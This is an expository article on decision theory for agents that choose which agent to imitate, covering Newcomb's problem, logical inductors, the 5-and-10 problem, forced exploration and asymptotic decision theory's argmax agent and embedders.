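# Decision theory for agents that choose which agent to imitate

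## Background: repeated decisions, predictors and beliefs about computations

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. A player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box, and may take the closed box alone or both. A predictor that is almost always right about such choices has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

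When the player chooses, the million is already either in the closed box or not, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only the closed box. Yet players who take both nearly always leave with 1,000 dollars, while players who take only the closed box nearly always leave with a million. Philosophers have argued about this conflict since Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. It arises because the predictor responds in advance to how the player chooses. If the player is a computer program and the predictor has read its code, the program's way of choosing affects both its choice and the forecast, so a different program would have led to a different forecast. An agent in that position cannot treat its choice as changing one thing while everything else stays fixed.

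In most decision theories, an agent chooses by comparing actions. In a smaller group, it compares whole agents, works out how well each would do in the problem, and does what the best one would do. The best-known formal version is asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016 and was revised in 2018. Its agents form their beliefs with logical inductors, a kind of idealised market in mathematical claims, and its results concern long runs of similar decisions.

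### Actions, policies and agents

Suppose the player meets the predictor once a day. Taking only the closed box on day 12 is an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for everything the player might observe. For example, a policy might take one box when the closed box is red and both when it is blue. An agent, in ADT's sense, is a computable sequence of functions, one for each round, and each function turns the current beliefs into an action. "Take one box if the probability that the predictor predicted one box is now above a half" describes an agent. It may act differently on day 12 and day 500 even if the boxes look the same, because by day 500 it has had longer to think and its beliefs have changed.

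Two agents can take the same action every day for a year and still differ, because they would have acted differently from each other if their beliefs had been different. A predictor who only observes their past choices cannot distinguish them, but one who reads their code can, and may fill the boxes differently for each. A theory based only on the agents' actions omits this difference.

### Uncertainty about what a program will output

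Someone can be unsure what a computer program will print because they don't know its input, and they can fix that by checking the input. They can also know both the program and the input but not have worked out the answer. For example, they may know that a program prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but not know which it is. This second kind of uncertainty is usually called logical uncertainty, and more thinking reduces it without any new observation of the world.

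Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show why with the same digit. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", in the logician's sense that the first cannot be true without the second. Under the probability axioms, a statement cannot be more probable than anything it implies. So a reasoner who obeys the axioms must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation.

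An agent in Newcomb's problem faces logical uncertainty about both the predictor's forecast and its own choice. The forecast may be the output of a program too slow for the agent to run in the time it has. The agent's choice is also the output of a program, and the agent cannot find it by simulating itself in full, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end. Much also depends on whether the agent or the predictor has more computing power. In a variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has no more computing power than the agent.

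### Logical inductors

A logical inductor expresses the probabilities of such claims as prices. On each day n, it gives every sentence of some formal language a price between zero and one dollar. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

A growing list of proved theorems accompanies the prices. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The list is reliable but slow, and the prices are meant to predict theorems before they appear on it.

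Traders keep the prices reasonable. A trader is a program that produces buy and sell orders each day, and its orders may depend on all the prices so far, including today's. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price changes them only slightly. Self-reference makes this continuity necessary. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader whose orders could jump might buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price from 50 cents up, so it would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

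On each day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under every assignment of true or false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with that day's list of theorems. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the prices. A computable process whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor for that sequence of theorem lists.

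Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, the proof appears on the list on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. After nine days the trader has spent 4.50 dollars, and nothing on the list yet rules out losing all of it. On day 10 it owns ten shares, which cost five dollars and are worth ten. Every later purchase is a sure gain of 50 cents, so the trader is 500 dollars ahead by day 1,000 and its profit keeps growing without limit. A constant price of 50 cents therefore fails the criterion.

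Now suppose the price rises after the proof is found, so that it is 50 cents below a dollar, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. The trader's further profit never reaches a dollar, and the criterion permits a finite profit. But the price has to approach a dollar quickly enough. If it were 1/n of a dollar too low on day n, the daily gains would add up without limit, and the trader would still exploit the market.

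Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of theorems. Their construction combines the traders into one supertrader, adding more traders each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. They consider the algorithm impractical, but it is useful as a proof that the criterion can be met.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but takes far longer than n days. A logical inductor's day-n price for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still tends to a dollar as n grows. If the price kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least five cents, and the criterion rules out such unlimited profits. Where no efficient method finds a pattern, prices settle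 at the observed frequency, so the claim that some hard-to-compute digit of π is a 7 is priced at about 10 cents. This kind of learning suits repeated decisions, because each round supplies the next sentence in a series, such as "the predictor forecasts correctly in round n".

The prices also work for sentences that refer to their own prices. For each n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 80 cents it falls on. ADT needs a theory of belief that can handle such sentences because its agents act on current prices, so a claim about what an agent will do next is ultimately a claim about prices.

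### Expected payoffs and conditional contracts

Choosing takes expected payoffs as well as probabilities. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that some formula pins down, for instance the payoff that a given program earns in round n. Divide the interval into k equal steps and average the prices of the claims that X lies above each step:

Eₙ(X) = (1/k) · [ Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/k) + … + Pₙ(X > (k − 1)/k) ]

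Here Pₙ is the price on day n. With k = 4 and prices of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expected value is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The definition sets k equal to n, so the estimate gets finer each day. This average can't exceed 1. The more obvious method, multiplying each possible value by its price and adding the results, could give a total above 1 early on, when prices may not yet reflect the fact that X has only one value.

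To ask what payoff to expect *if* the agent takes one box, one needs conditional prices. The price of φ given ψ is the usual ratio:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ), or 1 if the ratio would be 1 or more or if Pₙ(ψ) is zero

The cap is needed because, on an early day, the price of "φ and ψ" might be 12 cents while the price of ψ alone is one cent, which would make the uncapped ratio 1,200%. A conditional expectation is the average above, computed with conditional prices instead of ordinary ones.

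A conditional price corresponds to a conditional contract, a bet that traders can build from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of ψ costs 40 cents and a share of "φ and ψ" costs 30, so the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.75. A trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells three quarters of a share of ψ, also for 30 cents, so the combined trade costs nothing. If ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 25 cents when φ is true and loses 75 when φ is false. This is equivalent to buying a share of φ for 75 cents, with the purchase cancelled if ψ is false.

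Garrabrant and colleagues proved that conditioning a logical inductor on a fixed sentence ψ yields another logical inductor, for the old axioms plus ψ. This is less reassuring for decisions than for mathematics, because the axioms may refute ψ. Once the list contains both ψ and its refutation, no consistent marking of the sentences remains for valuing traders' shares, so any prices meet the criterion. If an agent's program in fact takes both boxes in round n, the axioms refute "the agent takes one box in round n". Contracts conditional on that sentence never pay out, so traders cannot make money by correcting the contracts' prices.

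### Sublinear regret

All of these results concern the limit. The prices in a well-behaved series eventually stay within any given margin of error, but the criterion doesn't bound how long this takes. It also requires a trader's total gains to be finite without limiting how large they can be.

Results about decisions therefore need a standard of success that tolerates a bad start, and the usual one is sublinear regret. Let uₜ be the payoff an agent receives in round t and vₜ the payoff of whatever one compares it with. The agent has sublinear regret against that comparison if its average shortfall per round has a long-run upper limit of zero or less:

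lim sup (T → ∞) of (1/T) · [ (v₁ − u₁) + (v₂ − u₂) + … + (v_T − u_T) ] ≤ 0

Suppose an agent does as well as its rival except in square-numbered rounds (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where it loses one unit. After t rounds, its total shortfall is about the square root of t. At t = 100 it has lost 10 units, or 0.1 per round, and at t = 10,000 it has lost 100, or 0.01 per round. The total grows without bound, but the average goes to zero, so the regret is sublinear. If the agent instead lost 0.1 units every round, its average loss would stay at 0.1 and its regret would be linear.

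In problems with predictors, we have to specify what an agent is compared with, because the comparison can determine whether the agent is judged to have done well. Suppose someone takes one box every day and collects a million dollars each time. They would have earned 1,000 dollars more each day by taking both boxes *as the predictor had already filled them*, so by that comparison their regret grows linearly. But they earn 999,000 dollars a day more than someone who habitually takes both boxes. ADT makes the second kind of comparison, using functions it calls embedders, which take an agent as input and return its payoff.

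### One decision is not a long run

Neither logical induction nor sublinear regret determines what an agent will do, or should do, on a single occasion. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if every price in a logical inductor is set to zero on day 23, the whole sequence is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit from one bad day. Sublinear regret also allows isolated mistakes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a mistake in round 23 adds at most 1 to total regret, and its effect on average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. If the only Newcomb's problem that matters arrives on day 23, an agent can therefore meet both standards whether it takes one box or two. The same holds for any other day, however late.

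A single case belongs to many series, so treating it as a member of a series doesn't settle which pattern should guide beliefs about it. For example, the sentence "the program outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to both the series "outputs 17 on input n" and the series "outputs n on input 32". The theorems cover both series but don't give a date by which the price must follow either pattern. Similarly, someone facing a new predictor could be in round 1 with this predictor or in round 5,000 with predictors in general.

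Repetition can also change the problem. If the predictor remembers earlier rounds, the player has a reason to take one box today, because doing so can lead the predictor to expect the same choice tomorrow. Any argument for taking one box when the player meets the predictor only once needs a different reason.

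## Why comparing one's own actions can mislead

An agent with a logical inductor could estimate the expected payoff of each action, given that it takes that action, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that this method can fail even when the choice is between five dollars and ten.

### The 5-and-10 problem

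In round n the agent outputs Aₙ, which is either 5 or 10, and receives the payoff Uₙ = Aₙ/10. Its program compares two conditional expectations:

take 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10), and take 10 otherwise

The correct values are 0.5 and 1, so one would expect the agent to end up taking 10. But Garrabrant described a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking 5.

In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day it spends this money on conditional contracts, which keeps the expected payoff of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The trader loses nothing on its bets about 5, because they were accurate, or on its badly wrong bets about 10, because those contracts are void when the agent does not take 10. It therefore still has all its money the next day and can do the same again.

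Another trader who sees that 10 would yield 1 can't profit by betting on it, because that bet is cancelled too. So nobody ever earns enough from such bets to outbid the first trader.

This shows only that some logical inductors fail. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat explained that researchers resort to such worst cases because the detailed behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. He expected the problems they find to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

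### Proofs instead of prices

A similar failure occurs in agents that use proofs instead of a market. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that searches for a proof that "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because, in logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So P does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long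 enough finds it and takes the $5.

A different search rule avoids this problem. The agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) collects every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, this outcome follows" and takes the action with the best outcome on that list. Suppose the axioms proved that the agent would not take 10. They would then also prove that taking 10 leads to the best possible outcome, since a false condition implies every outcome. The agent would then have a reason to take 10. Some false-looking implications can still be provable, as Benya Fallenstein pointed out in a comment, but only when the agent gets the best possible outcome anyway.

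The pseudonymous cousin_it replied to Garrabrant that the 5-and-10 failure comes from using market prices to approximate proofs, not from the proofs themselves. Eisenstat agreed that the example can be repaired. The agent takes 10 if the prices obey the rules of "and", "or" and "not", and everything already proved is priced at a full dollar. This works because "If Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" follows directly from the definition of the payoff, so the rich trader can no longer hold the conditional expectation at zero.

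The reply is right about this example. But agents need logical inductors mainly for problems where they cannot prove what each action leads to and must generalise from earlier rounds. As Eisenstat noted, the 5-and-10 problem only illustrates a difficulty that matters more in those cases.

### Forced exploration

If the problem is that bets on an untaken action never settle, the agent can take every action occasionally. This is forced exploration, often called epsilon-exploration after the small probability ε with which it happens. Garrabrant's version adds two lines to the agent's program. If the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, it takes 5. If the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, it takes 10. The agent compares expected payoffs only when neither line applies.

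With ε at 0.01, the agent takes an action whenever the market is more than 99% sure it won't. The price of a rarely taken action can't stay below one cent, because the agent would then take that action every time and anyone who bought at that price would collect a dollar. The price hovers around one cent, much as the price of the self-referential sentence hovered around 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict in which rounds the agent will take the action.

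The agent now occasionally explores by taking 10, which settles the contracts on 10. Each time, the agent receives 1, and the rich trader, who bet on a payoff of 0, loses money. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agent converges to taking 10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

The agent has to actually take the action, not just give it some probability. One reader of Garrabrant's post proposed giving money to traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that a conditional contract costs its owner nothing until the condition comes true, whatever probability the market gives it. Demski and Garrabrant give another reason why uncertainty is not enough. An agent might be nearly sure that it will take the left path, and believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect disaster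 on the right because it would be malfunctioning, so its forecast would contain no information about the path itself.

Exploration is risky because some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. The agent can explore less over time, and in some schemes the share of rounds spent exploring falls to zero, as noted in the discussion of *What would I do?*. For example, an agent that explored in round n with probability 1/n would explore about 14 times in the first million rounds. This lowers the average loss from exploring, but any one of those explorations could still be disastrous.

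### Agent Simulates Predictor

Exploration fails in a more basic way when someone is predicting the agent. Garrabrant changed the payoff to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent still earns slightly more for taking 10. It earns far more if the market expects it to take 5. This is Newcomb's problem with 5 in the role of one box and 10 in the role of both, and the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows no more than the agent does. The problem is a version of Agent Simulates Predictor. At the two extreme predictions, the payoffs are:

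| | Market certain of 5 | Market certain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes 10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

When the market predicts an agent's choice with certainty, an agent that always takes 5 earns 0.105 a round, and one that always takes 10 earns 0.010. Yet for any given prediction, taking 10 earns 0.005 more than taking 5.

Suppose the agent starts out taking 5 and explores with ε at 0.01. The price of "the agent takes 5" is about 0.99, so an ordinary round yields 0.104. When the agent explores, the price is still about 0.99, because the market can't predict exploration, and taking 10 yields 0.109. The agent sees the result of taking 10 only in these rounds, and 10 does better in all of them, so it switches to 10. Once the market adjusts, the price of "the agent takes 5" drops to about 0.01, and an ordinary round yields only 0.011. Exploring doesn't lead the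 agent back to 5, because taking 5 in an exploration round now yields only 0.006.

The agent has lost almost nine tenths of its income, even though its estimates are accurate. When it chooses in round n, it can look up Pₙ(Aₙ = 5), so it treats the prediction as the same whichever action it takes. The prediction depends on what the agent usually does, but comparing actions within a round leaves that out.

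Exploration gives this lesson only because the predictor can't see it coming. A much more powerful predictor could foresee the exploration rounds too. The prediction would then be high whenever the agent explored by taking 5 and low whenever it explored by taking 10, and the agent would see 5 rewarded. (Garrabrant used such a predictor to set up his second obstacle, a form of the problem called counterfactual mugging.)

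An opponent who predicts the agent can cause the same trouble. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to predict and copy its move. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent doesn't foresee its exploratory defections, so they earn the agent a high payoff. The agent learns to defect, the opponent comes to expect it, and both end up with the low payoff of mutual defection. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to applying for a job as a security guard when the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, which then benefits the applicant, but won't hire an applicant who routinely steals.

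*Predictable Exploration* considers letting the agent explore on a schedule that others can predict, and finds two problems. If the agent's own market can predict the schedule, it can predict the action in each round, and its prices for the other actions are again unreliable. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates encourages the other player to defect, so the agent would probably learn to defect too.

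Comparing actions by searching for proofs about their outcomes can also fail. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers an agent in Newcomb's problem that looks for a proof that some action leads to 1,001,000 dollars, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then nothing, and acts on the first proof it finds. The agent fails when it can search every proof in Peano arithmetic and the predictor searches only proofs up to a fixed length, but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger.

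Because the predictor's search is limited, the agent can trace it to the end and learn what is in the closed box. If the million is there, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the highest payoff it can prove is $1,000 from taking both boxes, so it takes both again. The predictor can prove all this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

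If the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent takes one box instead. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic proves only truths about such programs, so the agent can now prove that the predictor will be right about it, and therefore that taking one box yields the million. Extra computing power thus appears to hurt the agent in the first case, where it gets only 1,000 dollars. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes may still be correct there, since the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent.

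### Where a reinforcement learner can settle

A related result holds for ordinary learning algorithms, without a logical inductor. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Newcomblike decision processes. As in standard reinforcement learning, an agent moves between finitely many states, choosing an action and receiving a reward at each step, but here the reward and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's motivating example, drivers may cut off a type of self-driving car known to be careful, even on a day when it drives aggressively.

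A value-based learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each state, and corrects it from experience. Let π(a | s) be the probability that policy π takes action a in state s, and q_π(a | s) the true value of taking that action there while following π. The policy is strongly ratifiable if it only ever takes actions that are best given the policy itself:

if π(a | s) > 0, then q_π(a | s) ≥ q_π(b | s) for every action b

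Bell and colleagues proved that any policy the learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often, provided two conditions hold. In the limit, the learner must take only actions with the highest estimated value, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy converges. To see why, suppose the learner converged to a policy that sometimes took action a although action b was worth more under that policy. Its estimates would become accurate, so its estimate for b would eventually stay above its estimate for a by a fixed margin. The probability that it takes a would then tend to zero, so it would not have converged to that policy.

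In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. One box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 10p. Two boxes pay 15 with probability p and otherwise 5, so they are worth 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This is highest when p = 1, where the policy earns 10. But taking two boxes is worth 5 more than taking one at every p, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. So a learner that meets the two conditions can't settle on the best policy. Garrabrant's payoff has the same structure, with a gap of 0.005 instead of 5.

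The result depends on the predictor responding to the agent's probabilities. If the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, the problem becomes a standard one in which taking one box pays more. The result also depends on the agent continuing to explore. If it explores only finitely often, it may keep taking one box because it has stopped finding out what taking both would pay.

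A ratifiable policy can be the best one, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts a traveller's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find them. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability. A learner that always gives its favourite action nearly all the probability can't do this, so if it keeps exploring, it never settles on a policy.

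Bell and colleagues contrast their learners with those in other research that assign values to whole policies and usually converge to the best policy they consider. Someone outside the problem can compare policies easily. Demski and Garrabrant observe that, from the outside, solving a decision problem means finding an agent that does well when plugged into it. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent that reliably takes 5 scores 0.105, while one that reliably takes 10 scores 0.010. To make that comparison itself, an agent needs a description of the problem with a gap where the agent goes.

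## Choosing which agent to copy in a known decision problem

In asymptotic decision theory, such a description is called an embedder. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (Appel, 2018) defines an embedder as a sequence of functions, one for each round. The function for round t takes an action and a string of random bits, and returns a payoff between 0 and 1. The random bits cover any chance events in the problem, such as a coin toss. Evaluating the function may take far longer than the agent has before it must act, but some program must be able to approximate the probabilities of the different payoffs to any desired accuracy, given enough time.

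In the choice between five dollars and ten, the embedder gives F(5) = 0.5 and F(10) = 1, whatever program made the choice. If the problem includes a predictor, the payoff also depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do. One then has to insert the agent itself, because its action alone doesn't determine the prediction. Appel's formal definition uses only actions, but the post inserts whole agents, such as "always pick 1", in Newcomb-like problems.

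Each function covers one decision and its payoff. As Appel notes, this doesn't naturally extend to sequences of choices, where one move changes what later moves can achieve.

### Several embedders for one situation

In Appel's version of Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can take action 1, which corresponds to taking one box, or action 2, which corresponds to taking both. Action 2 earns 1,000 dollars. Whichever action it takes, the agent also receives 1,000,000 dollars times the probability that its own logical inductor assigns to it taking action 1.

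Suppose a program called Green is playing, and we want to know how some other agent b would do in its place. We could let b make the move and leave the prediction about Green as it is:

Mₜ(b) = 1,000 · I(b takes 2) + 1,000,000 · Pₜ(Green takes 1)

Here I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Or we could put b in both places, so that the prediction is about b too:

Fₜ(b) = 1,000 · I(b takes 2) + 1,000,000 · Pₜ(b takes 1)

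(A proper embedder would divide these sums by 1,001,000 to keep them between 0 and 1, but dollars are easier to follow.) If the market is 90% sure that Green takes action 1, and knows what the two simplest agents do, the results are:

| Agent inserted | M: only the move changes | F: the prediction changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always 2 | $901,000 | $1,000 |

"Always 2" wins by 1,000 dollars under M, and "always 1" wins by 999,000 dollars under F.

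Which function is right depends on how the predictor works. If it forecasts from a stored copy of Green's code, replacing Green leaves the forecast unchanged, and M is correct. If it examines whichever program is playing, F is correct. Green can't use its own payoffs to tell which is correct, because M and F agree when b is Green. ADT includes a method for choosing among embedders, but that method relies on a simpler agent that already has an embedder.

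### The argmax agent

The argmax agent starts with an embedder F and a finite list of agents. In round t it looks up the market's expected payoff for each agent a on the list, Eₜ(Fₜ(a)), and picks the agent with the highest. It then runs that agent on the current prices and outputs the resulting action.

The embedder appears only inside an expectation, so the argmax agent never has to evaluate it. The market can give a reasonable estimate of a payoff that would take years to compute. But the listed agents must all be computable, because the argmax agent needs an actual action from the one it picks, and it might pick any of them in any round.

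Each listed agent outputs a single action. An agent that needs to randomise can use self-referential sentences like those used for forced exploration, whose truth no trader can reliably predict. Alternatively, the available actions can include consulting a random number generator in the environment.

The argmax agent can do better than every agent on its list because it chooses again each round. Suppose the payoff is 1 for naming the next bit of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., and the list contains only "always 0" and "always 1". Each is right half the time. Once the market has learned the pattern, the argmax agent copies "always 0" in one round and "always 1" in the next, and is right every time.

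The argmax agent doesn't need to explore. In the 5-and-10 problem, a rich trader could keep the expected payoff of taking 10 near zero because its bets were void unless the agent took 10. Here the corresponding bet is about the payoff of "always 10" in the embedder, which a computation fixes at 1. The bet settles no matter what the argmax agent does. A trader who priced that payoff near zero would lose money every round, and traders who corrected the price would gain. The estimate therefore approaches 1, and the argmax agent takes 10 without having tried it. Appel likewise argues that, for embedders in general, the market can't undervalue an option forever, because a program can approximate the distribution of payoffs.

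This advantage depends on having the embedder. An exploring agent can learn what its untried actions would do by trying them, so it needs no theory of them. The argmax agent computes what they would do from the embedder, and if the embedder is wrong about the problem, the agent's estimates will converge to the wrong payoffs.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

When the argmax agent has the embedder F for Appel's problem and a list containing "always 1" and "always 2", the market quickly assigns probabilities near 1 to the two programs' actual outputs. The estimated payoff of "always 1" approaches 1,000,000 dollars and that of "always 2" approaches 1,000, so from some round on the agent copies "always 1" every time.

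The argmax agent's own payoff depends on a different prediction, the market's probability that it takes action 1. Suppose this probability is still 70% in round 100. The argmax agent then receives 700,000 dollars, even though the agent it copied is worth a million. But "the argmax agent takes action 1 in round t" is now true in every round, and Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor learns such patterns. The price of these sentences therefore rises to a dollar, the payoff rises to 1,000,000 dollars, and the average shortfall against "always 1" goes to zero.

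This reasoning is not circular, because the argmax agent compares "always 1" with "always 2", and its estimates for them don't depend on the market's prediction about the argmax agent. The exploring agent, by contrast, compares its own actions while holding the prediction about itself fixed, and in Appel's problem it ends up taking action 2 and earning about 1,000 dollars a round.

Under F, this result holds even if the list includes an opportunist, an agent that takes action 2 whenever the market gives more than 50% to the argmax agent taking action 1. When the market predicts with certainty that the argmax agent takes action 1, taking action 2 in that round would bring in 1,001,000 dollars. But under F, the relevant prediction is about the opportunist. The opportunist takes action 2 round after round, the market learns to predict this, and the opportunist's value falls to 1,000 dollars.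 Under M, where the prediction stays fixed, the opportunist would look better than "always 1" and the argmax agent might copy it.

A subtler opportunist watches the price of its own behaviour. It takes action 2 if the market gives at least 50% to its taking action 1, and action 1 otherwise. The price then settles near 50 cents, for the same reason that the price of the self-referential sentence settled near 80, and the agent earns about 500,500 dollars. More generally, suppose an agent takes action 1 in a fraction f of rounds, and the market's predictions match that fraction on average. Its average payoff is

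1,000 · (1 − f) + 1,000,000 · f = 1,000 + 999,000 · f

which is highest when f = 1. An agent that sometimes takes the extra thousand loses far more through the lower predictions.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an earlier forum post, considers the objection that this success rests on unrealistic thinking, because the prices in any particular round already reflect the prediction and a more realistic agent would see that action 2 pays more. The post replies that the realistic agent ends up with less money. It also argues that the copying procedure isn't at fault when copying goes wrong elsewhere, since the procedure only uses the embedder it is given. That seems right for this problem. The argmax agent does collect about a million dollars a round, but it does so because whoever wrote F had already worked out that the prediction follows the agent.

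### Parfit's Hitchhiker and XOR Blackmail

Appel is 90% confident that ADT also wins in Parfit's Hitchhiker and XOR Blackmail, but doesn't work through either problem. If the agent has a suitable embedder, the argument is easy to reconstruct.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in town. The driver is good at predicting people and will leave behind anyone who wouldn't pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller. The argmax agent evaluates each candidate agent by inserting it into both the driver's forecast and the decision in town. An agent that pays ends up with $999,000 in value and one that refuses ends up with nothing, so the argmax agent copies the one that pays.

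XOR Blackmail concerns a homeowner whose house may have termites, which would cost a million dollars to deal with. An accurate predictor knows whether the termites are there. It sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. Paying has no effect on termites, but it looks attractive because everyone who gets the letter and pays has no termites.

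If the chance of termites is 1%, a homeowner who refuses to pay gets the letter only when the house has termites, and loses 10,000 dollars on average. A homeowner who pays gets the letter only when the house has no termites, and loses 10,990 dollars on average, because they also pay 1,000 dollars in those 99% of cases. Refusing therefore scores better under an embedder that inserts the agent into both the predictor's forecast and the decision.

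Both results depend on what the embedder does not fix in advance. If the embedder for the hitchhiker problem started in town, after the lift had been given, not paying would be the better choice.

Appel also reports that ADT fails in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, provided it expects the agent would have paid on tails. ADT doesn't pay. When a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss, such as whether some digit of π is even, market prices may already reflect the answer when the agent chooses. If the answer is tails, every listed agent that pays has a lower expected payoff than one that refuses.

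### The original theorem and its conditions

According to *2016 in review* (2017), an annual report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's researchers first tried to apply logical inductors to decision problems in 2016. One of ADT's inventors later recalled that the exploring agents came early that year and ADT came late that year. The archive of GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the forum LessWrong, shows that a user called gallabytes posted a link to the paper *Asymptotic Decision Theory* on 15 October.

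The paper's version of the argmax agent, SADT, also takes an embedder and a list of agents and imitates the agents that do best. But the agents in its list output probability distributions over actions, and SADT blends these distributions with a "soft" argmax. This gives no weight to agents whose estimated payoff is more than a small number η below the best, and divides the weight among the rest.

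For example, one could weight each agent by η minus its shortfall, or 0 if that is negative. With η at 0.1 and estimated payoffs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50, the weights would be 0.1, 0.05 and 0. SADT would then copy the first agent with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third.

An ordinary argmax can switch from one agent to another when the prices barely move. If the payoffs depend on predictions of the agent, its behaviour may then flip back and forth around a threshold. A soft argmax changes the probabilities gradually, so the agent's behaviour and the predictions may stabilise together.

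Appel later dropped the distributions, because using them means assuming that an agent can randomise perfectly. A real agent has to use a source of randomness, which may be correlated with other things in the environment, including a predictor.

According to the paper's second theorem, SADT dominates every agent on its list in the limit as η shrinks to zero, meaning that it has sublinear regret against each of them on a given embedder. If so, an agent could match the best of any finite list of competitors without knowing in advance which was best. The proof needed restrictions on both the agents and the embedder.

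Every listed agent must converge to a single distribution over actions, and the embedder must converge to a single payoff whenever the inserted agent converges. Each listed agent then has a limiting payoff. Because the list is finite, there is a gap between the highest limiting payoff and the next highest. Once η is smaller than that gap and the market's estimates are accurate enough, SADT gives weight only to agents with the highest limiting payoff.

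The embedder also had to be continuous: if two agents' distributions over actions are close enough, their payoffs must be close too. The proof inferred that SADT's behaviour converges to that of an agent in the best group, and continuity then implied that its payoff converges to the same value. (Appel found that the inference about SADT's behaviour is wrong, because agents with equal payoffs can behave differently.)

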